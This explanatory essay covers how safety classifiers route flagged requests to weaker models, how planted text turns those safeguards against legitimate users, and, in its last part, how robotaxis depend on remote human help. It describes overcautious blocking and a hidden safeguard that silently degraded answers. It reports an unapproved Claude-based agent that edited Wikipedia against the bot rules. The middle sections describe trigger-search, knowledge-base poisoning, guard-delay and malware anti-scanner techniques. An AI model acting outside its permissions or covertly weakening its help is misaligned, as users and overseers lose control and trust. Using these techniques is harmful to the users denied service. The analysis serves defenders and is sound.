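Anthropic set the threshold so low that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. An unusual but harmless request on a sensitive subject is therefore likely to go to the weaker model. Random typing probably won't, because these classifiers respond to particular subjects.

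### One request, from classifier to notice

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks Fable 5.2, the current version, why her login page still accepts expired passwords. This is ordinary debugging, but it resembles a search for a security hole.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check. A probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activations, screens all traffic. It sends anything related to cybersecurity to a separate LLM trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. The safeguard is therefore itself a small cascade, so the larger classifier doesn't have to run on every request.

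If the system flags the shop owner's question, the category determines what happens next. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* with the charges in Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*.

| Category | Where the request goes | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
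| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Development of frontier LLMs | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Nowhere; the request gets no answer | Yes |

In Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 answers her question in the same conversation. She sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until she switches back. If she turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and she decides what to do. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may not answer her either.

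Developers who use Claude through its API have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a refusal and its category. Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three models to try in order.

The refusal arrives as a successful response, so ordinary error monitoring won't detect it. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and set an alert for the difference between the two counts.

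Anthropic now uses the same design for its Opus models, one tier down. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 for sensitive biology requests and a small set of frontier LLM development tasks.

### How far one flag spreads

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of past chats, web search results, files and content from connected services. Anthropic warns that text the user didn't type can therefore trigger a block. A student who uploads a long virology paper and asks for help with the bibliography might lose Fable because of a paragraph she never read. (Someone else could also plant such text on purpose.)

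A flag can also affect later requests. After a conversation in the API falls back, Anthropic records which model answered and keeps that record for about an hour. During that time, later requests in the conversation go straight to that model if the developer has fallbacks turned on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes the model.

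Sticky routing can greatly increase the share of harmless requests that the weaker model answers. Suppose a user's software sends 40 harmless requests in one conversation within an hour, and each has a 1% chance of setting off the classifier, independently of the others. Without sticky routing, the weaker model would answer 1% of the requests on average. With it, about a third of such conversations would switch to the weaker model at some point, and that model would answer about 18% of all requests.

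That calculation probably overstates the harm. The text that caused the flag stays in the conversation, where the classifier would read it again at every turn. Anthropic's stated reason for sticky routing is to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail. The effect is also limited to one conversation, and a new conversation starts on Fable.

Developers may find these later answers hard to spot. An API response normally contains a marker where one model took over from another. When sticky routing sends a request directly to the weaker model, the response has no marker because no model declined that turn. The developer has to check the response's model name or usage record instead.

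The fallback also depends on spare capacity. If the fallback model is overloaded, or the customer has used up its allowance of requests to that model, the API returns the refusal instead. Anthropic tells developers to plan for the number of refusals they expect, because otherwise "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load."

An app that normally gets 20 flagged requests a minute might have a fallback model that can handle only 30. If one person sends another 40 a minute, half of the 60 flagged requests will get no answer, probably including some from honest customers whom the classifier flagged by mistake. A limit on flagged requests per user would stop one account from doing this. It would be fairer than limiting each user's share of strong-model requests, because it wouldn't affect customers who merely ask hard questions.

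Only a safety classifier can trigger the fallback, so if Fable itself is overloaded, the API returns an error instead of sending the request to a weaker model.

### The hidden safeguard

Users can see all the fallbacks described so far, but at launch Fable 5 also had a safeguard they couldn't see. It covered requests to help build frontier LLMs, such as requests to design specialized chips or systems that train a model across many computers. According to the original passage from Anthropic's system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), Fable would keep answering these requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training.

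Ready, a developer who had trained his own ranking model for a travel app, objected that he would no longer know whether a bad answer meant that the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden rule had taken effect. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, though they seemed quite sensitive, but called the hidden filter the damaging part.

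Anthropic reversed the policy on June 11, two days after the launch. Flagged requests in this area would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It called the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals.

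Anthropic's explanation is sound but incomplete. An attacker who sees a notice learns at once that the last attempt failed, and this feedback is useful in the same way as the model names that OpenRouter reports, which helped Tang and colleagues imitate its router. But hiding the safeguard also hides its mistakes. An honest user who sees a fallback can complain or try another product, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. Outsiders also can't easily measure how often a hidden safeguard is wrong, so they would have had to take Anthropic's word that false positives were rare.

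### Charging for refusals

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained to developers that, at launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had produced any output. A failed attempt to get past the classifier therefore cost nothing. Anthropic has since changed this, and probing some of its visible safeguards now costs money.

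Anthropic now charges for such blocks in biology, frontier LLM development and reasoning extraction. It says it aims to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale", and it chose these categories because it measured few false positives in them as of September 2026. Blocks for cybersecurity and other harms are still free if they come before any output. In every category, if a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and whatever the model had written. A fallback answer costs extra, although Anthropic usually gives a credit so that customers don't pay twice to store the conversation for reuse.

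At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a 2,000-token attempt costs two cents. Ten thousand attempts cost $200 and a million cost $20,000. This would hardly stop a state laboratory, but it could discourage someone running an automated search on a small budget. Refused requests also count against the customer's rate limits, which slow probing even in the free categories.

Anthropic charges by the token, so an honest user with a long document can pay more per blocked request than someone sending short probes. A biologist who submits 100,000 tokens of papers and gets flagged pays about $1 for the blocked request, before any discount for stored text, and then pays for the answer from Opus. Sticky routing sends her next questions straight to Opus, so she doesn't pay for another blocked request each time.

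Even when a classifier has a low false-positive rate, most of the users charged for flagged requests may be honest. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 harmless requests, so honest users would receive about ten of every eleven charges. Anthropic's documentation doesn't give the figures needed to tell whether the real proportion is similar.

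Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't meant to block that kind of request. Fable's classifiers are meant to block much of professional virology, toxicology and drug design, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. A well-meaning vaccine researcher can therefore have a request blocked even though the block doesn't count as a false positive. Anthropic warns that Fable is unsuitable for this work, and it has a verification program that gives life science organizations less restricted access to its models.

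The reasoning extraction category is meant to stop competitors from copying the model, but Anthropic explains that these refusals usually come from prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning, for example in a scratchpad section before the answer. An honest developer might have put such a section in an app's standing instructions. If it triggered a refusal on each of 10,000 daily requests of 3,000 tokens, the developer would pay $300 a day and customers would get no answers.

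The charge seems defensible as a deterrent to very large searches, but it also falls on users whose requests were blocked by mistake. Refunding the blocks that Anthropic later accepts were mistakes would remove much of this unfairness, and would cost little if false positives are as rare as Anthropic reports.

### How often harmless requests fall back

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fortune (2026) reported the equivalent figure, that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. Both figures reflect every fallback, including those Anthropic intended, so neither is a false-positive rate. They also measure sessions rather than requests, and the share of requests flagged can be much lower. If each session contains 20 requests and one in 20 sessions has a single flag, the classifier has flagged 0.25% of requests.

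Fortune (2026) reported a much smaller number, 0.03%, as Anthropic's estimate of the share of traffic that the hidden safeguard would affect, so it excludes cybersecurity and biology. Ready described it as 0.03% of developers, which is a different measure because one developer can send thousands of requests and have only a few flagged.

Complaints began within days. Matt Suiche of the AI security startup Tolmo told TechCrunch that a request to "write secure code" was enough to cause a downgrade, according to The Context (2026). He thought the trigger seemed to be based on keywords. Anthropic describes its classifiers as trained AI systems, which can still react too strongly to certain words. In a later post on its cybersecurity rules, Anthropic listed secure coding and debugging among the uses it doesn't intend to block, so the downgrade Suiche described was a false positive by Anthropic's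 own definition.

Independent benchmark results showed that the classifiers flagged requests unevenly from one test to another. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, which let Opus 4.8 retry any request Fable refused. Counting refusals as failures instead lowered Fable's score from 75.14% to 74.92% on the company's overall index, and from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

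The drop of almost 38 percentage points comes from questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly. More than 37% of the questions must therefore have triggered a flag, even though researchers have used these exam questions for years. When results are averaged over all subjects, only the scientists affected by an error rate like that are likely to notice it.

The same results support the fallback design. The combined system placed second on the test with Opus answering the blocked questions, but it would have placed 94th if those questions had been refused. But a test with short, known answers probably understates what a scientist loses when Opus takes over in a long project, because Anthropic reports that Fable's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task.

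The cybersecurity classifier became stricter and later more precise. On June 12, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after the US government placed export controls on it. The controls followed a report that researchers had bypassed a safeguard. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

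Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then narrowed the filter in August, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its staff rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked a range of experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and sensitive research. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now rarely fall back to the weaker model.

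In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, counting both intended and mistaken ones. Suppose they fell from 1,000 to 150. If 100 of the original flags were intended and the new classifier kept all of them, false positives would have fallen from 900 to 50, a cut of 94%, but a third of the remaining flags would still be mistakes. The 85% figure is good evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't measure how likely a harmless biology question is to fall back.

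Anthropic used an LLM to pick out purely defensive sessions from two older models' cybersecurity traffic. Fable 5.1, released in September, blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic also began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have and attackers often don't, but it still blocks such searches in compiled programs. On the help page that covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic still warns of "high fallback rates" in routine cybersecurity work, so the shop owner with the login problem may well still be sent to Opus.

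### How OpenAI handles suspected misuse

OpenAI had started moving users flagged for suspicious activity to a weaker model four months before Fable's launch. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety policy. It had no definitive evidence of that capability but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced automatic monitoring for suspicious activity and warned that it might affect legitimate developers while the company adjusted the classifiers.

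Some users then got answers from the older GPT-5.2 without being told. In *Ask HN*, a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a paying customer said the model suddenly became slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logs, and an entry from February 12 listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. Other users attributed some of the flags to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed.

OpenAI told affected users that they could regain access by verifying their identity, according to a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum. It also said it planned to add notices telling users when it was rerouting them, which means it was already downgrading people without those notices. This seems to have been an unfinished feature, unlike Anthropic's hidden safeguard, but a customer who got worse code couldn't tell the difference.

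The bigger difference was in how much a flag covered. Claude's fallback applies to a request or a conversation, while OpenAI's message was about users who had lost access to the model. Judging an account over time can help catch an attacker who splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, but it can also cost an honest security engineer access to the better model for unrelated work.

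OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6, published later in 2026, replaced the silent switch with a delay. OpenAI says a suspicious request goes through an extra automatic check, and then either the answer continues or the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. While waiting, the user may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently.

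If an account sends many requests that the system flags as risky, the extra checks may temporarily apply to everything it sends to the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, even a request to fix a spreadsheet. New flags can extend this period. OpenAI also planned to link the checks across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so activity in one could slow down the other. A user can report a mistake with the thumbs-down button, but this doesn't immediately lift the checks.

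OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the current API rules for models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, including GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. Requests then return an error, and the rules don't include a fallback to a weaker model. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain, presumably because it has less history from which to judge them.

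If a company attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the person responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, the whole organization may lose access, so one user's requests could shut down an app for all the others. A company that believes OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore its access before the seven-day restriction ends.

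## Planted text that makes a safeguard stop someone else's session

Safety classifiers also check text the user didn't type, so anyone who can put text where someone else's model will read it can try to trigger the classifier in that person's session. If it works, the victim asks for something harmless and gets a refusal because of a sentence on a web page, in a shared document or in a code repository. This is a form of denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable to its users.

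The attack works on safeguards that fail closed, or block when in doubt. This is sensible when the person blocked is the one who wrote the dangerous text. But a model's context (all the text it reads before it answers) often has several authors, and the classifier judges it as a whole, so anyone who can add text to the context can stop the session.

Agents, programs in which an LLM decides which pages to open and which tools to use, are especially exposed because they read so much. If one web page in a thousand contained a trigger and an agent read 50 random pages per session, the safeguard would stop about 5% of its sessions. *AgentSys* (2026), discussing planted instructions generally, points out that attackers can plant text across many pages without interacting with their victims. An attacker who knows which page a particular agent reads needs to plant the trigger only on that page.

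### A test string that ended conversations

Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's classifiers could stop an answer while the model was still writing it. An app could be left with half an answer and no message explaining why. Developers needed a way to test that their software handled these refusals without writing a request that broke the rules. Anthropic therefore documented a fixed string that triggered a refusal, as Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*.

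Antivirus companies have had a similar test input since the early 1990s. The EICAR file is a harmless 68-character program that most antivirus products treat as a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to check the smoke detector. The file's creators used only keyboard characters so that a helpdesk worker could read them out over the telephone.

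According to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), the original definition was too loose because it required only that a file begin with the string. When a worm appeared that began with the string, many products reported it as the harmless test file. Some products also flagged files that had the string somewhere in the middle. Since 2003, the definition has allowed nothing after the string except up to 60 blank characters, so a scanner that follows it ignores a copy pasted into a document.

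Anthropic's string had no such restriction and could work in the middle of a long context. A rule like EICAR's would have prevented most of the misuse that followed, though not every attack of this kind. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) showed that attackers could extract the patterns a virus scanner looks for and use them to attack someone's data through the scanner.

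### Keeping Claude away

In early 2026, people began adding the string to web pages to keep AI systems away. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by LLMs, put it on every page of a personal site. When someone asked Claude about one of those pages, the app paused the chat and showed a message that its safety filters had flagged the chat. The method was unreliable, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page from before the change and ignored the string in some parts of the page. A site owner may have good reasons to turn away AI systems, but the string could stop the chat of a reader who had nothing to do with the spam.

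The best-known target was TomWikiAssist, a Claude-based agent that edited Wikipedia in March 2026 without the approval that bots need. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the bot went silent after an editor posted the string on its talk page. Another editor then blocked the account, which could explain some of the silence. But *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's blog, reports that TomWikiAssist's scheduled sessions ended every time they fetched the talk page, and that the agent took twelve hours to find the cause.

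When an editor posted the string again about a week later, nothing happened. Gizmodo reported that the kill switch didn't work, which seems to be true only of this later attempt. The Wikipedian reported that an editor found evidence in the agent's public code history that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) said that the string didn't affect its responses, which fits with a filter being in place by then.

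Wikipedia's editors were defending their site against a bot that broke its rules. But anyone with an account can edit a talk page, and the same post would also have stopped an agent that someone was using legitimately.

### Why the refusals continued

An LLM doesn't remember earlier requests, so an app typically resends the conversation history with every new message. If the history contains a trigger, the classifier reads it again each time, and even a harmless follow-up gets a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers they must reset the context after a refusal, or the refusals will continue.

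This made TomWikiAssist hard to repair. Its logs showed policy violations instead of errors, which suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. The operator first took away its Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept ending because earlier runs had stored the string. He then had to clear the stored context and add code that replaced the string in anything the agent fetched. If he had only cleared the context, the agent's next visit to the talk page would have put the string back.

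One planted text can also stop work for many people if their material shares a context. Suppose the parcel company has an LLM summarize 200 complaints every night. If the company sends all 200 in one request, one customer's complaint can stop the whole summary, whereas if it sends each complaint separately, she can stop only the summary of her own. Olejnik recommends this kind of isolation in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*. Isolation costs more, since the company has to send its instructions 200 times, and the model can no longer compare complaints with each other.

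Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behavior as of May 2026, so the string no longer triggers the refusal. Replayed history can still block a session after an ordinary false positive. *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, an unofficial troubleshooting page, describes sessions in June 2026 in which a mistaken flag on routine coding work led the system to block every later message, even "hi". The page is weak evidence of how common the problem was, but such repeated blocking is what one would expect when the flagged text stays in the context.

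### Triggers without a test string

Researchers had already shown that attackers don't need an official string. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first posted in October 2024, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied how to make a safeguard reject harmless requests. Their attacker gets a short piece of text into the template that a victim's software adds to every request, for example by exploiting a software flaw or by offering a free template for download. The safeguard then rejects the victim's ordinary questions.

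To find a trigger, the attacker starts with an openly harmful sentence. They swap and delete pieces to make it shorter and less obviously dangerous, while checking that the safeguard still flags harmless requests that contain it. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried this on three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and on Vicuna, an older chat model that refuses unsafe requests itself. The table shows the share of harmless test requests that each model rejected when the attacker had access to the model's internal parameters and the trigger had to work across several kinds of task.

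| Safeguard | Trigger at the end | Trigger at a random place | Average length of end trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 53.5% | 42 characters |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% | 35 characters |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 40 characters |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 94.3% | 28 characters |

Each version of Llama Guard was more vulnerable than the last, particularly to triggers inserted at random positions. Restricting the trigger search to English words and banning a list of toxic ones hardly weakened the attack. Under these restrictions, triggers of about 49 characters added to the end of requests still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.6% of them.

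Attackers who could only send queries did worse. With triggers at the end, they blocked 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3, 53% on GPT-3.5 and 16% on GPT-4o. Triggers made for Llama Guard 3 worked on 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o's better reasoning protected it. But the GPT tests measured the models' own refusals, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a company put a small classifier in front of a strong model.

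They also tried two existing defenses, one that makes random changes to the text and one that adds a protective prompt. Both reduced the attack's success, but with either one in place the safeguard caught fewer than 30% of the unsafe requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of the safe ones, so an operator would do better to protect the template itself.

### Poisoned knowledge bases

If the victim's software searches for text, an attacker can interfere with it without breaking in. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the LLM with the question. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted passages that resembled an expected question closely enough for the search to find them but also contained a forbidden request. The model then often refused to answer the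 real question.

With one planted passage per question, GPT-4 failed to answer 79% of the questions on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, and about 25% on two other benchmarks. Suo and colleagues had first removed every question that the system couldn't answer without an attack, so these weren't ordinary failures. On the other two benchmarks, GPT-4 still answered about 70% of the questions when a planted passage reached it, so the search wasn't the main reason the attack succeeded less often there.

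The planted passages made up at most 0.112% of each collection, but the collections held millions of texts, and the attacker had to write thousands of passages to target thousands of questions. Shutting down a whole service this way would take a lot of work. A few passages might be enough to target one company's product name or one politician. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring a request that is plainly out of place.

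### Guards that never finish

By 2026, many agents used an LLM guard to review each action before they carried it out. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked these guards by delaying their verdicts, which didn't require a false positive. Their planted text imitated the layout of the guard's own safety analysis, so the guard kept extending the analysis. Text developed on one small open model also worked on other models, making the guard's reasoning 18 to 24 times as long on Gemini 3 Flash and 39 to 63 times as long on DeepSeek-V3.2.

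The operator can set a time limit on the guard's checks, but must then choose whether to block or allow an action when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested both choices with an agent doing ten shopping tasks on a website that contained hidden text. With a 30-second limit and a rule to block, the guard's delays stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks instead of its usual five. With a rule to allow, it completed six, but in one of those it filled in payment details and submitted the purchase, and ten of its eleven actions in that task went through without a finished check. The unchecked payment is more important than the difference between five and six completed tasks, which may be due to chance in a sample of ten.

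When several agents share a guard, an attack on one agent also delays the others. In a test with four worker agents, one poisoned worker occupied the guard for more than 12 minutes, and the others waited about two minutes each. Planted text can also persist without a replayed conversation. If someone adds it to a code repository's introductory file, every agent that later opens the file will read it, including other developers' agents. Zhou and colleagues calculate that this could raise the time spent on safety checks in a 15-step coding task from about two minutes to an hour.

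A filter for planted instructions gave the attack text a risk score below 0.001 because the text read like ordinary safety documentation. The paper also argues that a more capable guard is more vulnerable because it follows the planted layout more closely. Its web test doesn't fit this claim well. Under attack, checks by GPT-4o-mini took about 28 times as long, while those by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, took only 7 times as long.

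### When a refusal looks like a clean result

In June 2026, the writers of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through packages of shared code, put a passage about weapons at the top of a malicious file. The passage was in a comment, which a computer skips when it runs the program, according to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). An LLM scanning the file for malware would still read the passage and might refuse to continue, which would interrupt the security team's work.

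Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave the file to several models. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis in the chat app, through the API and in a coding agent. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chat app. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model had no such block, so they read the whole file and identified both the malware and the planted text. In some blocked cases, the model had started to describe the malicious code before the safeguard erased its answer.

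The safeguard failed closed here, but a scanning system could still fail open if its software treats a refusal as "nothing found" and lets the malware through. Cohen recommends treating the planted text as evidence against the file and never counting a refusal as a pass. The passage doesn't affect conventional scanners. Researchers at the security company Socket, quoted by SC Media, called the technique a practical trick against careless systems that rely on an LLM first, but not a "magical bypass" of other detection.

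### Recovering from a planted trigger

Replacing a known string before the model reads it is easy, and it worked for TomWikiAssist's operator. It doesn't protect against text that an attacker has newly written or found by search, so an operator also needs a way to recover after a refusal.

Recovery is easier if the software tracks where each piece of text came from. After a refusal, it can retry with only the user's own words and the company's documents. If that works, outside text probably caused the refusal, and the operator knows not to blame the user. This matters most where a provider judges accounts over time, as OpenAI does, because an innocent customer could lose access after repeated flags from planted text. Tracking sources doesn't prevent the refusal, though. Claude's safeguards blocked Cohen's file no matter how he supplied it. A provider also can't simply set its classifiers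 to ignore outside text, because a user who wanted forbidden help would then put the request in a file.

Anthropic also suggests removing or rephrasing the turn that caused the refusal. This is simple if it was the last message. If the trigger is somewhere among 64 retrieved passages, the software can find it in about six attempts by repeatedly testing half of the remaining passages, though the provider may charge for blocked attempts. Finding several triggers would take longer. If the user asked about the page that contained the trigger, she still gets no proper answer.

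Operators can also set alerts for a sudden rise in refusals. Suppose the parcel company normally sees 20 refusals a day. If someone plants text in a popular help article and raises that number to 300, the alert will go off. But if an attacker targets one customer and all five of her requests are refused, the total rises only to 25. Counting refusals per session would catch her case, and listing the documents that the affected sessions had in common would help staff find the poisoned article.

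Anthropic advises falling back to another Claude model, but if the software sends the same context, the planted text goes with it and may trigger that model's safeguards too. A safer fallback leaves out the outside text or doesn't use an LLM. Frichette suggests a stored answer, a fixed rule or a person. For automated reviews, Olejnik recommends marking the item as "assessment incomplete" and checking it another way.

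Having an employee review every item the scanner refuses closes the gap, but attackers can then target the employee's time. If each review takes ten minutes, 48 planted files will fill an eight-hour shift.

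## Human staff as the last tier: robotaxis and public offices

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could stop a driverless taxi by putting an orange traffic cone on its hood. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* opens with one such incident, in which the car's side lights started flashing orange and it stopped moving. The protesters expected it to stay there until someone came and removed the cone. The cone is a physical object that forces escalation, because the car can't resolve the scene and a person has to deal with it.

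The protesters belonged to Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars and for public transportation. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a "Week of Cone" timed for a state commission's vote on letting the two companies expand. The group told people to choose empty cars. It also avoided bus routes, according to Connecticut Public (2023), presumably because a stopped taxi would have delayed the bus passengers the group wanted to help. Cruise said the cones had little effect on its fleet, and Waymo called the tactic vandalism, according to Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared*. The commission approved the expansion.

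### Who has to act when a car is unsure

Waymo's self-driving cars send a request to a remote operations team when their software is uncertain how to proceed (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). According to a Waymo letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the remote staff answer questions and suggest paths around obstacles, but they don't steer, and the car's software doesn't have to follow their suggestions. A car may send a request even when its software is confident enough to proceed without help. Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

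A remote assistant can't lift a cone off a hood, though, so someone on the street has to do it, such as a roadside crew, a passer-by or a firefighter. Placing the cone takes a few seconds, while sending a crew across the city might take half an hour.

Neither company told reporters why a cone disables its cars. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who studied open-source driving software, told KQED that engineers make self-driving cars as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious. The cars may then stop when it would be safe to continue. A safety classifier that blocks when in doubt similarly stops some harmless chats to avoid missing harmful ones, but a stopped car can also obstruct the street.

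### Whether cones still stop the cars

Cones placed on the road still stopped Waymo's cars in November 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls his own car in front of a Waymo, places cones around it and throws eggs at it. The cones trap the car because its software treats them as marking a no-go zone. He egged Waymos seven times in October, costing the company about $2,000 in total. Prosecutors declined to press charges because they saw no damage and therefore no crime.

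That differs slightly from the 2023 tactic of putting a cone on the car's hood, which is an unusual input for its sensors. A cone on the road is a familiar object with a clear meaning. Waymo may have trained its cars to handle a cone on the hood, but there seems to be no recent public test.

Cones don't always stop a robotaxi either. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said his Waymo drove through the cones on Highway 101 and then sped up. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo also issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic, according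 to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

These failures limit what Waymo can do about the man in Denver. If its cars responded less to cones, his trick would stop working, but more cars might drive into construction zones. Regulators are pushing for the cars to respond more to cones.

People can disrupt robotaxis without using a cone. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, describes a stunt that sent 50 of the cars to the same street. Each order was ordinary on its own, so a detector of unusual inputs would not have flagged any of them.

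### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A power outage, not an attack, caused the largest known overload of Waymo's remote staff. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car first sent the remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

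Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission its account of the evening in a filing in January. The city's transportation agency replied with its own records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its cars handle them without notable problems |
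| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of blocked streets than at any other time that day |

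Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Under the commission's definition, they logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that only an expert reviewing each stop could tell whether the car needed help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, a spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

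The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many others because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city counted at least four.

A second queue formed at Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. While they were on hold, they couldn't tell Waymo which cars were blocking an ambulance. Waymo blamed the surge in requests from its cars for the hotline delays too, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

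### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so they send fewer requests.

The second change looks like the better one. Hundreds of cars were sending nearly the same question, and knowing that the district had no power was enough to answer much of it. Hiring enough people to answer each car separately would have meant paying a large staff to wait for a rare event. But the change also means that humans check fewer crossings. How much this reduces safety is unclear, since humans make mistakes too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal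 investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

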